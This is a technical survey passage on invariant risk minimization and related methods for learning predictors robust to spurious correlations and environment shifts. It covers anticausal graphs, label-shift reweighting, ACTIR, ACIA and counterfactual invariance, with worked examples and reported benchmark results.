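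The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) used Colored MNIST. The label records whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, with 25% of the labels flipped at random, so no predictor can exceed 75% accuracy from the digit alone. Color agreed with the label in most training images but in only 10% of test images. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network that saw only grayscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM greatly reduced the network's reliance on color but did not eliminate it, which may help explain the much larger worst-case error that Jalaldoust and colleagues later found for IRM on this task.

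### What the linear theorem guarantees

The result that connects the training environments to all others assumes that the label is a linear function of hidden variables Z₁ plus noise independent of Z₁. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may be related to Z₁ and the noise in any way, and these relations may change between environments. The observed features are a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and a linear map can recover Z₁ from them. X₁ and X₂ in the example fit this setup without the mixing.

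Suppose φ is a linear map of rank r on d features, so it keeps r independent combinations of them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if the same classifier on φ's output is best in each of more than d − r + d/r training environments, it is also best in every other environment the model allows. The training environments must differ enough that none is redundant, a condition they call linear general position. Each additional environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of false solutions.

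For 20 features, the theorem requires more than 12 environments if the representation has rank 10, and more than 39 if it has rank 1. These numbers are often higher than necessary. The formula gives more than three environments for the two-feature example, where two were enough, and Colored MNIST had only two training environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear representations, such as those a neural network learns from images.

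The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues proved a version for finite samples that allows the IRM penalty to be as large as a small number ε instead of exactly zero. With high probability, the learned linear predictor is then within √ε of the ideal one once the number of samples reaches the order of 1/ε². Halving this distance means dividing ε by 4, which multiplies the sample size in the bound by 16. ERM remains biased even with unlimited data.

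If P(Y|X) is the same in every environment and only the distribution of the features changes, both methods approach the same predictor with similar amounts of data, so IRM offers no clear advantage.

Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to labels that are polynomial functions of their causes, but the number of environments must then grow as n^p for n features and a polynomial of degree p. A quadratic function of 20 features would need on the order of 400 environments. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai discovered an error in the original proof of the linear result. According to an erratum, the current version fixes the error and the main findings are unchanged.

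### Four ways to link color and label

The original Colored MNIST lets the label determine the color, which makes color an anticausal feature. Ahuja and colleagues built three more variants to see whether the source of the spurious link matters:

| Variant | Why color and label are linked in training | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Images whose color matches the digit's class are more likely to enter the dataset | IRM and ERM similar |
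| Confounded | The random event that flips a label also influences the color | Error 0.45 for IRM, 0.7 for ERM |
| Anticausal | The label determines the color, with some noise | IRM better |
| Hybrid | Each image gets its color by the confounded or the anticausal mechanism, at random | IRM better |

The confounded result is less encouraging than the comparison with ERM suggests, because the digit alone would allow an error of 0.25 and guessing gives 0.5. In this variant, the color indicates whether the label has been flipped, so color and digit together give the right label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. The test environment reverses the relation between color and flipping. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that removing spurious links may take more samples when they are due to confounding than when they are anticausal.

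Even this variant leaves the label's own cause unconfounded, since the event that flips the label does not influence which digit appears in the image. The linear theorem and the finite-sample result both require the label's noise to be independent of Z₁, which keeps the average label given Z₁ the same in every environment. They therefore cover only confounders of the spurious features.

### When there are too few environments

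*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) raises the most direct objection to the theory, which is that the linear theorem applies to representations of a given rank, but nothing in the IRM objective ensures that training will find one. The theorem therefore motivates the objective but doesn't guarantee its solution. It also doesn't cover cases with fewer environments than it requires.

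Their own model is simple enough that we can use it to answer that question. It starts with a label of +1 or −1, which has the same frequencies in every environment. The label then produces two groups of features, each with Gaussian noise. The first group has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of the second group, the environmental features, differs in each one. The predictor's input is some function of both groups.

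If that function is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, any nontrivial linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. If it is linear but there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint while using the environmental features. That solution has a lower training loss than the predictor IRM is meant to find, so solving the IRM problem perfectly gives the wrong predictor.

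For example, suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, the brightness and warmth of an image's background. Each feature has independent noise of variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. When the label is +1, brightness and warmth average 1 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has variance 2 and averages 1.5 for label +1 and −1.5 for label −1 in both, so it appears invariant.

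Now add a truly invariant feature that averages 1 or −1 depending on the label, with noise of variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is wrong in 15.9% of cases. One that uses only the background sum is wrong in 14.4%, and one that uses both is wrong in 7.2%. All three satisfy the IRM constraint, and the one that uses both has the lowest loss. But its error rises to about 53% in a new environment that flips the signs of the average brightness and warmth in the first environment. A third training environment in which both averaged 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would then average 2.

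This threshold agrees with the example X₁ → Y → X₂, which has one unstable feature and two environments. It is much harder to meet for images, where there could be many unstable features and datasets often come from only a few sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have fewer environments than even invariant features.

One response is to use more of the graph. Suppose the environment affects both X₁ and X₂ in X₁ → Y → X₂. Within any one environment, X₁ and X₂ are then independent given the label Y, because the only remaining path between them runs through Y. A method could split its representation into causes and effects of Y, and also require this independence between the two parts. This requirement excludes some false solutions but would not settle the background example, where brightness, warmth and the invariant feature are all independent of one another given Y.

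### Nonlinear representations and the gap between IRM and IRMv1

For nonlinear functions, having more environments than unstable features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor with two modes. They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would.

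This predictor has almost no IRM penalty, because the part of the training data outside the balls is exponentially small in the number of environmental features. Distinguishing it from the ideal predictor would take exponentially many samples. But most data from an environment that differs moderately from the training ones lies outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

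The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalty can't reliably exclude it, but not that ordinary training of a neural network would find it. The IRM network in the 2019 experiment kept most of its accuracy when the colors reversed. A defender of IRM can also argue that no method can learn how a completely flexible function should behave where there are no data. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on a simple final classifier to extend the learned rule to new regions. The construction shows that a simple classifier is not enough when the representation it uses can be arbitrarily complex. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can be trusted here only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should also do well.

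*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1, the practical penalty, can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated IRM, and can therefore generalize worse than ERM. The paper traces this failure to the difference between the full IRM constraint, which covers every possible final classifier, and the linear version, which covers only rescaling.

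Suppose a predictor outputs 1 for half the patients and 2 for the other half. In hospital A, the true outcomes in the two groups average 1 and 2. In hospital B, they average 0 and 2.5. The same output means different things in the two hospitals, so the full constraint fails. Yet the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both. In hospital B, multiplying the predictions by a number slightly above 1 would help the second group as much as it would hurt the first. If the classifier could also add a constant, the penalty would detect this predictor, but it could still miss others with more than two output values.

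*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also finds that IRM can yield a suboptimal predictor even after capturing the right invariances, because the loss is not invariant across environments. A predictor can make the best use of its representation in every environment and still have a larger error in some than in others. The invariant predictor with the lowest total training loss may therefore not be the best one in other environments.

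These objections concern how to find an invariant predictor. They do not affect the claim that the label's relation to its direct causes stays the same under interventions on everything else. When the causes are among the columns of a table, ICP can still use that claim with a statistical guarantee. With images, a learned representation must first recover the causes, and the guarantees for the linear case require many environments.

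In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues use, the label causes every feature, yet an invariant predictor exists. They note that the arrow between the label and the invariant features could point the other way without changing the data. Both readings are possible only because the label has the same frequency in every environment. If that frequency varied, no single classifier on those features would be best everywhere, as with the X-ray sign at Mount Sinai and NIH.

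## When the label causes the features

In an anticausal problem, features unaffected by the environment have the same distribution within each class across environments, but the probability of the label given those features changes with the label frequencies. Label shift alone is therefore enough to make IRM fail, because IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every training environment. Wang and Veitch conclude that no representation satisfies the IRM constraint in a typical anticausal problem.

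Ignoring the features doesn't help either, because the best constant prediction is the label's frequency, which might be 0.5 in one hospital and 0.1 in another. The main exception, as before, is a representation that identifies the label without error.

IRM may also select an unstable feature over a stable one. Suppose half the patients in one hospital are sick, and a scanner tag appears on 80% of sick patients' images and 20% of healthy patients' images. In a second hospital, 32% of patients are sick, and the tag appears on 50% of sick patients' images and about 6% of healthy patients' images. In both hospitals, the probability that a patient is sick is 0.8 with the tag and 0.2 without it. The tag passes the IRM test because the change in how staff use it happens to cancel the change in disease rates. A real sign of disease that appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients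 in both hospitals would fail.

### Reweighting to common label frequencies

The mark in the earlier example is such a sign. A patient with the mark had a 0.8 probability of disease at the first hospital, where half the patients were sick, and 0.31 at the second, where 10% were. Of 1,000 patients at the second hospital, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy, and the mark appears in 80 of the sick and 180 of the healthy. We can imitate a hospital where half the patients are sick by counting each sick patient 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each healthy one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The marked patients then count as 400 sick and 100 healthy, so the probability of disease for a patient with the mark is 400/500 = 0.8, the same as at the first hospital.

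Wang and Veitch build this correction into IRM. They choose a reference distribution P₀(Y) for the label, such as equal frequencies, and weight each example in environment e by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y). The new constraint is that a single classifier w must minimize the weighted loss in every environment:

w minimizes E_e[ P₀(Y)/P_e(Y) × L(Y, w̄(φ(X))) ] over all classifiers w̄, for every e

They prove that if the graph is anticausal, every representation with representation-given-label invariance satisfies this constraint, whatever P₀ is. To see why, split the average by label:

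Σ_y P_e(y) × [P₀(y)/P_e(y)] × E_e[L | Y=y] = Σ_y P₀(y) × E_e[L | Y=y]

The weighting cancels each environment's label frequencies. Within each class, φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment, so the average loss within a class, E_e[L | Y=y], doesn't depend on e. Any given classifier therefore has the same weighted loss in every environment, and the same classifier minimizes that loss in all of them.

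The converse doesn't hold, because the constraint concerns only the best classifier. A representation can satisfy it while its distribution within a class still differs between environments. Invariance of the representation given the label is in turn weaker than counterfactual invariance, which requires that the output would not change if the spurious factor Z had been different. If the light was on equally often across training clinics for patients with retinopathy, and likewise for those without it, the photograph's brightness would satisfy both statistical conditions but still depend on the light.

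The weights also require labeled examples of every class in every training environment, and they become very uneven when a class is rare. In the pneumonia study, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays were positive, so equalizing the classes would make each positive image count about 82 times as much as a negative one. A few unusual cases could then dominate the estimate.

### IRM's demonstration task with unequal labels

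Wang and Veitch tested the correction on a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the task used to introduce IRM. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two features, also +1 or −1. One feature stands for the digit's shape and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The other stands for color and agrees with the label 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time in the four training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

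With equal label frequencies, IRM finds the right predictor, which follows shape. Wang and Veitch then made the label +1 in 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of the training examples and left the test labels balanced. They trained IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, with and without the weights. A positive output is a prediction of +1:

| Shape | Color | Output of IRM | Output of reweighted IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
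| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

IRM now predicts +1 only if shape and color are both +1. The stated probabilities imply that this rule is right in 42.5% of test cases, worse than guessing. The reweighted version relies almost entirely on shape and reaches 75% accuracy, the best possible for a predictor that ignores color.

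The weights are harmful if the features cause the label. In a second experiment, shape caused the label, and the label frequencies differed because the shape frequencies did. Ordinary IRM correctly used shape and ignored color, but the reweighted version output zero for every input.

Weighting by the label disturbs the stable relation between shape and label. Shape agreed with the label in 75% of cases in every environment, but after weighting it agrees in about 61% of cases in two environments and 72% in the other two, so no useful predictor is invariant.

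When the labels are balanced, the data are consistent with either causal direction between label and features, as in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The two versions of IRM then give the same answer, which is why the original demonstration worked even though its labels caused the colors.

Researchers often balance classes before applying IRM, according to Wang and Veitch, and many don't report doing so. Balancing amounts to assuming that the label causes the features, even though it looks like a routine step to help with training. Two teams that say they used IRM may therefore have enforced different invariances.

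### How much the risk can change in a new environment

Suppose a representation does have representation-given-label invariance, and someone trains a classifier w on it in environment e. Wang and Veitch give its risk in a new environment e′ as

R_e′ = E_e[ P_e′(Y)/P_e(Y) × L(Y, w(φ(X))) ]

This is the earlier calculation with the new environment's label frequencies in place of P₀. The risk is a weighted average of the classifier's risks on each class, and only the weights can change.

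Suppose a classifier misses 40% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Its error is 8.5% where 10% of patients are sick and 22.5% where half are, and it can't exceed 40% however many are sick. A classifier that relies on color or on a hospital's tag has no such limit, because its error within a class can rise to 100%.

The formula also limits how much the risk can grow. If no label becomes more than twice as common, the risk can at most double. Wang and Veitch think that limited label shift is common in practice, in which case a predictor trained on an invariant representation should remain nearly optimal. But positive X-rays were 28.5 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, and for a shift that large the formula allows the risk to grow up to 28.5-fold, which makes the limit of little use.

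A bounded risk can still be far from the lowest achievable one. Following the mark has a constant error of 20%, while declaring everyone healthy has an error of 10% where only 10% of people are sick. The formula also holds only if each class still produces the same distribution of φ(X) in the new environment, and a different scanner could change that distribution.

### Estimating the new label frequencies

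A predictor trained with equal label frequencies gives probabilities that are correct for a population with the same frequencies. Bayes' rule is enough to convert them to correct probabilities for a hospital whose disease rate is known.

The new hospital usually has no labels, so it can't count its disease rate directly. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the rate from unlabeled features. Its opening example is a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients are positive. In January it starts to flag 5% of patients. Since the detector hasn't changed, the patient population must have. The true rate may be higher than 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

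Their graph is the simplest anticausal one, Y → X, and only the label frequencies change between the training and target populations. They assume that every label in the target population also occurs in training. They also need a classifier whose average outputs differ enough between classes that its confusion matrix, which records how often each true label receives each prediction, is invertible. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated.

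The method, black box shift estimation, has three steps:

1. Measure the confusion matrix on labeled training data that the classifier has not seen.
2. Run the classifier on unlabeled target data and count how often it predicts each label.
3. Solve for the label frequencies that would produce those counts.

The calculation that recovered a disease rate of 0.1 from a mark on 26% of scans used this method, with the mark as the classifier. Dividing by 0.6, the difference between the mark's frequencies in sick and healthy patients, was its last step and magnifies any sampling error in the 26%. If the mark appeared in 55% of sick and 45% of healthy patients, dividing by 0.1 would magnify the error tenfold.

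Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true frequencies as both datasets grow. The bound on the squared error of the estimated weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, and it grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. It doesn't depend on the number of features, which is an advantage for images. After estimating the new frequencies, they retrain the classifier with each example weighted by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one.

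Lipton and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. It estimated the weights more accurately than an older approach that matches feature distributions directly. The older approach was also too slow for more than about 8,000 examples. They created the shifts by resampling the digits, so the label-shift assumption was true by design.

They acknowledge that the assumption fails whenever an unobserved variable affects both features and label. As a check, they suggest reweighting the training data to the estimated label frequencies and comparing its features with the target's. A large mismatch is evidence against label shift, and a match is weaker evidence for it. With a single yes-or-no feature, a match is no evidence at all, because every share of marked patients between 20% and 80% corresponds to some disease rate. The new scanner in the earlier example, which also produced marks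 on 26% of scans, would pass this check.

Changing the lighting or staining fluid also violates the assumption, because it makes images of the same disease look different. But the equations only require the classifier's predictions to have the same distribution within each class. A classifier that uses only an invariant representation would meet that condition even if the raw images did not. The method can therefore supply the label frequencies, which an invariant representation does not provide, as long as the representation is still invariant in the new hospital.

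### Learning the invariant part without observing the spurious factor

The most direct way to learn such a representation is to penalize differences between environments within each class. The network then learns features that look similar for sick patients in hospitals A and B, and similar for healthy patients in the two hospitals. This requires labeled data from several environments but no record of what differs between them.

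Wang and Veitch show that matching feature distributions within each class is the correct requirement for their anticausal graph, in which only the distribution of the hidden confounder U changes. Any path from the environment to the invariant features runs through Y or is blocked at a collider, so conditioning on Y removes the association. They also cite a comparison by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in which methods that match features within classes consistently beat methods that match them across the whole population. Wang and Veitch attribute this result, after the fact, to the test problems being anticausal.

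Jiang and Veitch use a different consequence of nearly the same graph in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022). They divide the features into a part that Z affects and a part it doesn't, and assume that neither part influences the other. The two parts are then independent given the label. In the retinopathy example, brighter photographs would be no more likely to show damaged vessels among patients with the disease. The assumption would fail if nurses turned on the light more often for the most severe cases.

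Their method, ACTIR, learns two functions at once. One, g(X), is meant to capture the stable part, and the other, h(X), the unstable part. In each environment, the full predictor is

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e × h(X)

where M_e is a set of weights specific to that environment. Training rewards g for predicting well alone and the sum for predicting well in each environment. A penalty discourages correlation between the two parts within a class. Since only the weights on h may differ between environments, g should end up with the relations that don't change.

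ACTIR needs labeled data from several training environments, but it doesn't need measurements of Z or even knowledge of what Z is. In a new environment, it can use g alone, or it can use a few labeled examples to adjust the final layer and exploit how the unstable features relate to the label there.

Jiang and Veitch tested both uses. In the synthetic data, a stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time, while an unstable one agreed 95% and 70% of the time in training but 10% in the test. Color MNIST had similar percentages, with shape as the stable feature and color as the unstable one. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from five hospitals, labeled by whether a tumor is present. Jiang and Veitch trained on three hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on the fifth. MAML is a method for adapting quickly to new tasks.

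| Method | Synthetic data | After 10 labels | Color MNIST | After 10 labels | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 11.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 70.8% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| MAML | 17.1% | 44.0% | 22.2% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| ACTIR | 74.8% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 85.3% | 77.7% |

On the synthetic data, ACTIR matched IRM before adaptation, and after adaptation it came close to the 90% accuracy available from the unstable feature. IRM's representation discards that feature, so additional labels can't recover it.

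The Color MNIST results depend partly on how Jiang and Veitch tuned the methods. In their validation environment, color agreed with the label only 20% of the time, so choosing settings by validation accuracy relied on knowing that the relation between color and label could reverse. All four methods had this advantage, but a hospital preparing for an unknown change would not have it.

Results on ordinary photographs and drawings were mixed. Jiang and Veitch tested ACTIR on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, after balancing the labels across the four styles. ACTIR was the most accurate method on three styles, with 82.6% on paintings compared with 79.3% for ERM, but the least accurate on sketches, with 62.1% compared with 65.4% for ERM. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the three training styles were too similar, because they all had color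 and the sketches had none. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with unequal label frequencies, ACTIR led on two collections and was slightly behind on the other two.

They also built a case in which ACTIR should fail. One feature caused the label and directly influenced the unstable feature, so the two features were no longer independent given the label. IRM reached 69.6% and ACTIR 43.5%. Ten labeled examples raised ACTIR to 64.2%, still below IRM.

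ACTIR is not guaranteed to find the right division, even when its graph is correct. Independence within each class is necessary but not sufficient, and the penalty checks only for a lack of correlation, which is a weaker condition. Jiang and Veitch leave formal guarantees, perhaps based on how diverse the training environments are, to future work.

### When the spurious factor is known

Sometimes people know the spurious factor Z and have recorded it, such as the scanner used for each image. The graph is then Y → X ← Z, with an unstable association between Y and Z. The features that Z doesn't affect are independent of Z given Y, so training can directly penalize the model's dependence on Z given Y instead of relying on differences between environments. One training environment can be enough if Z varies within it.

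Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) study this approach in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They use auxiliary labels to record the shortcut during training, and they penalize representations that violate the independences implied by the graph. The network doesn't need these labels for new patients because it has already learned to ignore the shortcut.

Makar and colleagues focus on tasks where the stable features alone are enough for the best possible accuracy on data like the training data. The network uses the shortcut only because it is easier to learn, so removing it need not reduce accuracy, unlike in Colored MNIST, where color adds real information during training. They report, from both theory and experiments, that their penalty makes predictors more robust to shifts. They also find that the penalty uses limited data better than standard penalties do,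 even if the training data contain no shortcut.

The result depends on naming the right factor. A penalty on scanner type does not reduce a model's reliance on room lighting unless the two are correlated.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies the same graph to text and corrects for the shortcut at test time. Its example is a set of biographies in which the label is a person's occupation and the shortcut is gender. Occupation, which may be correlated with gender, determines content such as job duties, while gender determines names and pronouns. The method assumes that the shortcut and all its possible values are known. It has a language model rewrite each biography for a chosen gender, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged.

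A perfect rewrite shows directly what the text would have been with another value of the shortcut, which is closer to counterfactual invariance than an independence penalty can get. But content about the shortcut can't always be separated from content about the label. A sentence about the first woman to run a surgical department contains evidence of both gender and occupation, so removing one may damage the other.

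### Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) introduces a more ambitious method, Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions (ACIA). It assumes the graph Y → X ← E, so the environment affects the features directly, as a hospital's staining procedure does. The paper's diagram also includes a confounder, such as age, that affects both disease and symptoms, but the formal problem statement omits it.

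Behnam and Wang say that ACIA doesn't require an explicit causal structure. This means the user doesn't have to write down equations or a detailed graph. The method still assumes that the label causes the features, and it needs labeled data from several environments.

ACIA learns two representations in sequence. The first retains the effects of both the label and the environment on the features. The second is computed from the first and should keep only what the label explains, so that it is independent of the environment given the label. A classifier uses the second representation. Training minimizes the loss in the worst training environment plus two penalties:

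- The first penalty compares the average second-level representation between environments after accounting for the label.
- The second compares the label expected from the representation with the label expected under an intervention on Y.

The first penalty is weaker than the invariance it is meant to encourage. It compares only averages, and the formula as printed combines the classes before the comparison. If a feature were higher for sick patients at one hospital than at another, but lower by the same amount for healthy patients, the differences could cancel and the penalty would be zero.

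Behnam and Wang model interventions as changes to probability distributions. Their framework covers perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes, and imperfect ones, which only change how those causes influence it. They also derive bounds, based on how far the distributions shift, on the gap between performance in training and in new environments.

They tested ACIA on four datasets: digits with colors, digits with rotations, simulated images of moving balls (where the label is the balls' positions) and Camelyon17. The results table gives the following accuracies:

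| Dataset | ACIA | Best of ten other methods | ACTIR | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 99.2% | 95.5% | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| Rotated digits | 99.1% | 93.5% | 72.0% | 85.5% |
| Ball positions | 99.98% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.4% | 65.5% | 60.5% | 52.0% |

Accuracy was nearly the same under imperfect interventions, including 84.4% on Camelyon17. No predictor based on shape can exceed 75% on the original Colored MNIST, so the 99% on colored digits must come from a different version of the task and is not comparable with IRM's 66.9% on the original.

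The Camelyon17 comparison needs more caution. Jiang and Veitch obtained 77.7% with ACTIR and 71.6% with IRM on the same dataset, far above the 60.5% and 52.0% that Behnam and Wang report for those methods. Different networks or training procedures may explain some of the gap. ACIA leads the best other method in Behnam and Wang's table by 19 percentage points, but its lead over the earlier ACTIR result would be about 7.

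Three of the competing methods score 41% or less on this yes-or-no task, where random guessing would score 50%. Two of them, DANN and Rex, have identical values on all four reported measures, which may be a copying error. The paper's text gives ACIA's accuracy on Camelyon17 as 87.0% in one place and 84.4% in another. Establishing the size of the improvement would require an independent comparison with equally well-tuned methods, including plain ERM, which the table omits.

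Behnam and Wang plan to extend ACIA to graphs in which some features cause the label and others are its effects.

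## The case for choosing the invariance from the causal graph

Reweighting by label made IRM work in the anticausal version of the two-feature task but made it fail when shape caused the label. Some researchers conclude from failures like this that no invariance is right for every problem. They define what a good predictor should ignore, then use the causal graph to work out which independence the predictor must satisfy.

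### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from stress tests, in which someone changes an irrelevant detail of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review, for example, shouldn't change its sentiment score. Let Z be the factor that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the features as they would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

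f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

We can't confirm this from ordinary data, because we observe each case with only one value of Z. But the causal graph implies an independence that we can test if the data include Z or a proxy for it.

Veitch and colleagues compare two tasks. In the first, the label Y is a movie review's star rating, and Z is the movie's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the task is anticausal. In the second, Y is whether readers vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. In both tasks, a hidden common cause U may link Y and Z. For example, fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than horror fans, and book buyers may write more positive reviews and cast more helpful votes.

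Write Xₛ for the stable part of the features, meaning the part that Z does not affect. The two graphs connect it to Z differently:

- **Movie ratings:** Xₛ ← Y ← U → Z. Conditioning on Y blocks the path, so a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- **Helpful votes:** Xₛ → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider, so the path is closed unless we condition on Y, and the predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z.

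Suppose 70% of the romantic comedies in a dataset have good ratings and 30% of the horror films do. A model that predicted every rating correctly from the text would output "good" for 70% of the romantic comedies and 30% of the horror films. It would satisfy the first condition and violate the second, so penalizing violations of the second would push the model away from the correct ratings.

The direction of the arrow isn't always enough to choose between the conditions, because Y and Z may also be associated through how examples entered the dataset, as when it includes only movies with at least 100 reviews. When the text causes the label, the right condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y if selection is the only source of the association and the part of the text that Z affects adds no other information about the label.

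Satisfying the right independence condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose women write half of all reviews, and a model gives high scores to positive reviews by women and negative reviews by men. If women's and men's reviews are equally likely to be positive, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones get high scores, so the score is independent of sentiment. Yet changing the sentiment of any review would flip its score.

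### Tests on review text

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the independence conditions help in practice by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs between values of Z, and the conditional penalty does so within each class.

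In an anticausal test with star ratings as labels, a spurious factor was planted in reviews by changing common words, such as "the" to "thexxxxx". Reversing the planted change altered the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one. The marginal penalty also greatly reduced accuracy.

They then used real sentiment as Z and swapped positive and negative adjectives as the stress test. When the label was whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, which is anticausal, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps. When the label was helpfulness, the marginal penalty was the correct choice and made the model less sensitive. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance on test data where the association between sentiment and helpfulness was strongly reversed. The penalties that matched the causal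 structure lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data, where sentiment was a useful clue.

In these tests, Veitch and colleagues controlled the strength of the spurious association through subsampling and the choice of vote threshold. A third test used an association already present in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The task is anticausal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label. They often used words like "not" for contradictions, which associated negation with that label. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

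Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail is an effect of sentiment, so an invariant predictor cannot use it, even if detail makes reviews more helpful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is therefore not always the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

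### One class of shifts and three families of graphs

Wang and Veitch extend this approach to problems where nobody recorded Z and the data show only which environment each example came from. They call their class of shifts Causally Invariant with Spurious Associations (CISA). Each environment e must have the form

P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P₀(X, Y, Z | U) × P_e(U) dZ dU

P₀ is the same in every environment, so the environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden variable U. In the retinopathy example, U links room lighting to the disease.

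Environments that differ only through changes to U are a narrower class than the one ICP and IRM assume, which allows interventions on any variable except the label. With this restriction, more relations stay the same across environments, including some in anticausal problems.

Wang and Veitch prove that every graph in their class belongs to one of three families. U must be a common cause of Z and Y, but it must not confound Y with the stable part Xₛ. If Y causes Xₛ, U must act on Y directly, which gives the anticausal family. If Xₛ causes Y, U can act on Y directly, which gives the confounded-outcome family, or through Xₛ, which gives the confounded-descendant family. It cannot do both, because it would then confound Xₛ and Y.

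| Family | How E is connected to Y and Xₛ | Implied invariance | Performance in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | E → U → Y → Xₛ | φ(X) ⊥ E \| Y | Risk changes only with label frequencies |
| Confounded-descendant | E → U → Xₛ → Y | Y ⊥ E \| φ(X) | The same predictor stays optimal |
| Confounded-outcome | E → U → Y ← Xₛ | φ(X) ⊥ E | No general guarantee |

The third column gives their matching theorem. A counterfactually invariant representation depends only on Xₛ, so it satisfies any independence condition that the graph implies for Xₛ. The converse does not hold, as with the conditions on Z.

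Diagnosing disease from retinal photographs is an anticausal problem because the disease causes the vessel damage seen in the photograph. Conditioning on the disease blocks the path from the clinic to the damaged vessels. This gives representation-given-label invariance, meaning that among patients with the same disease status, the representation φ(X) has the same distribution at every clinic. The risk formula for anticausal problems then applies, so a classifier trained on φ(X) remains nearly optimal if disease rates change little.

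In the confounded-descendant case, suppose a hospital predicts a disease from many medical tests. Some tests measure causes of the disease and others measure its effects, and patient demographics influence the results in ways that vary between hospitals. If local diet affects the disease only through body mass, two patients with the same body mass have the same risk, even if they live in regions with different diets.

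IRM was designed for this setting. Here an invariant representation gives a robust predictor, in the sense that no other predictor built on the representation does better in any environment. The predictor's error rate can still vary between environments.

For the confounded-outcome case, the example is again review helpfulness, with product types as environments. Suppose half the reviews of both books and electronics are detailed. Book buyers are generous and mark 90% of detailed reviews and 50% of short ones as helpful, while electronics buyers mark 60% and 20%. Whether a review is detailed has the same distribution in both environments, as the matching theorem requires. But the correct probability that a detailed review is marked helpful is 0.9 for books and 0.6 for electronics.

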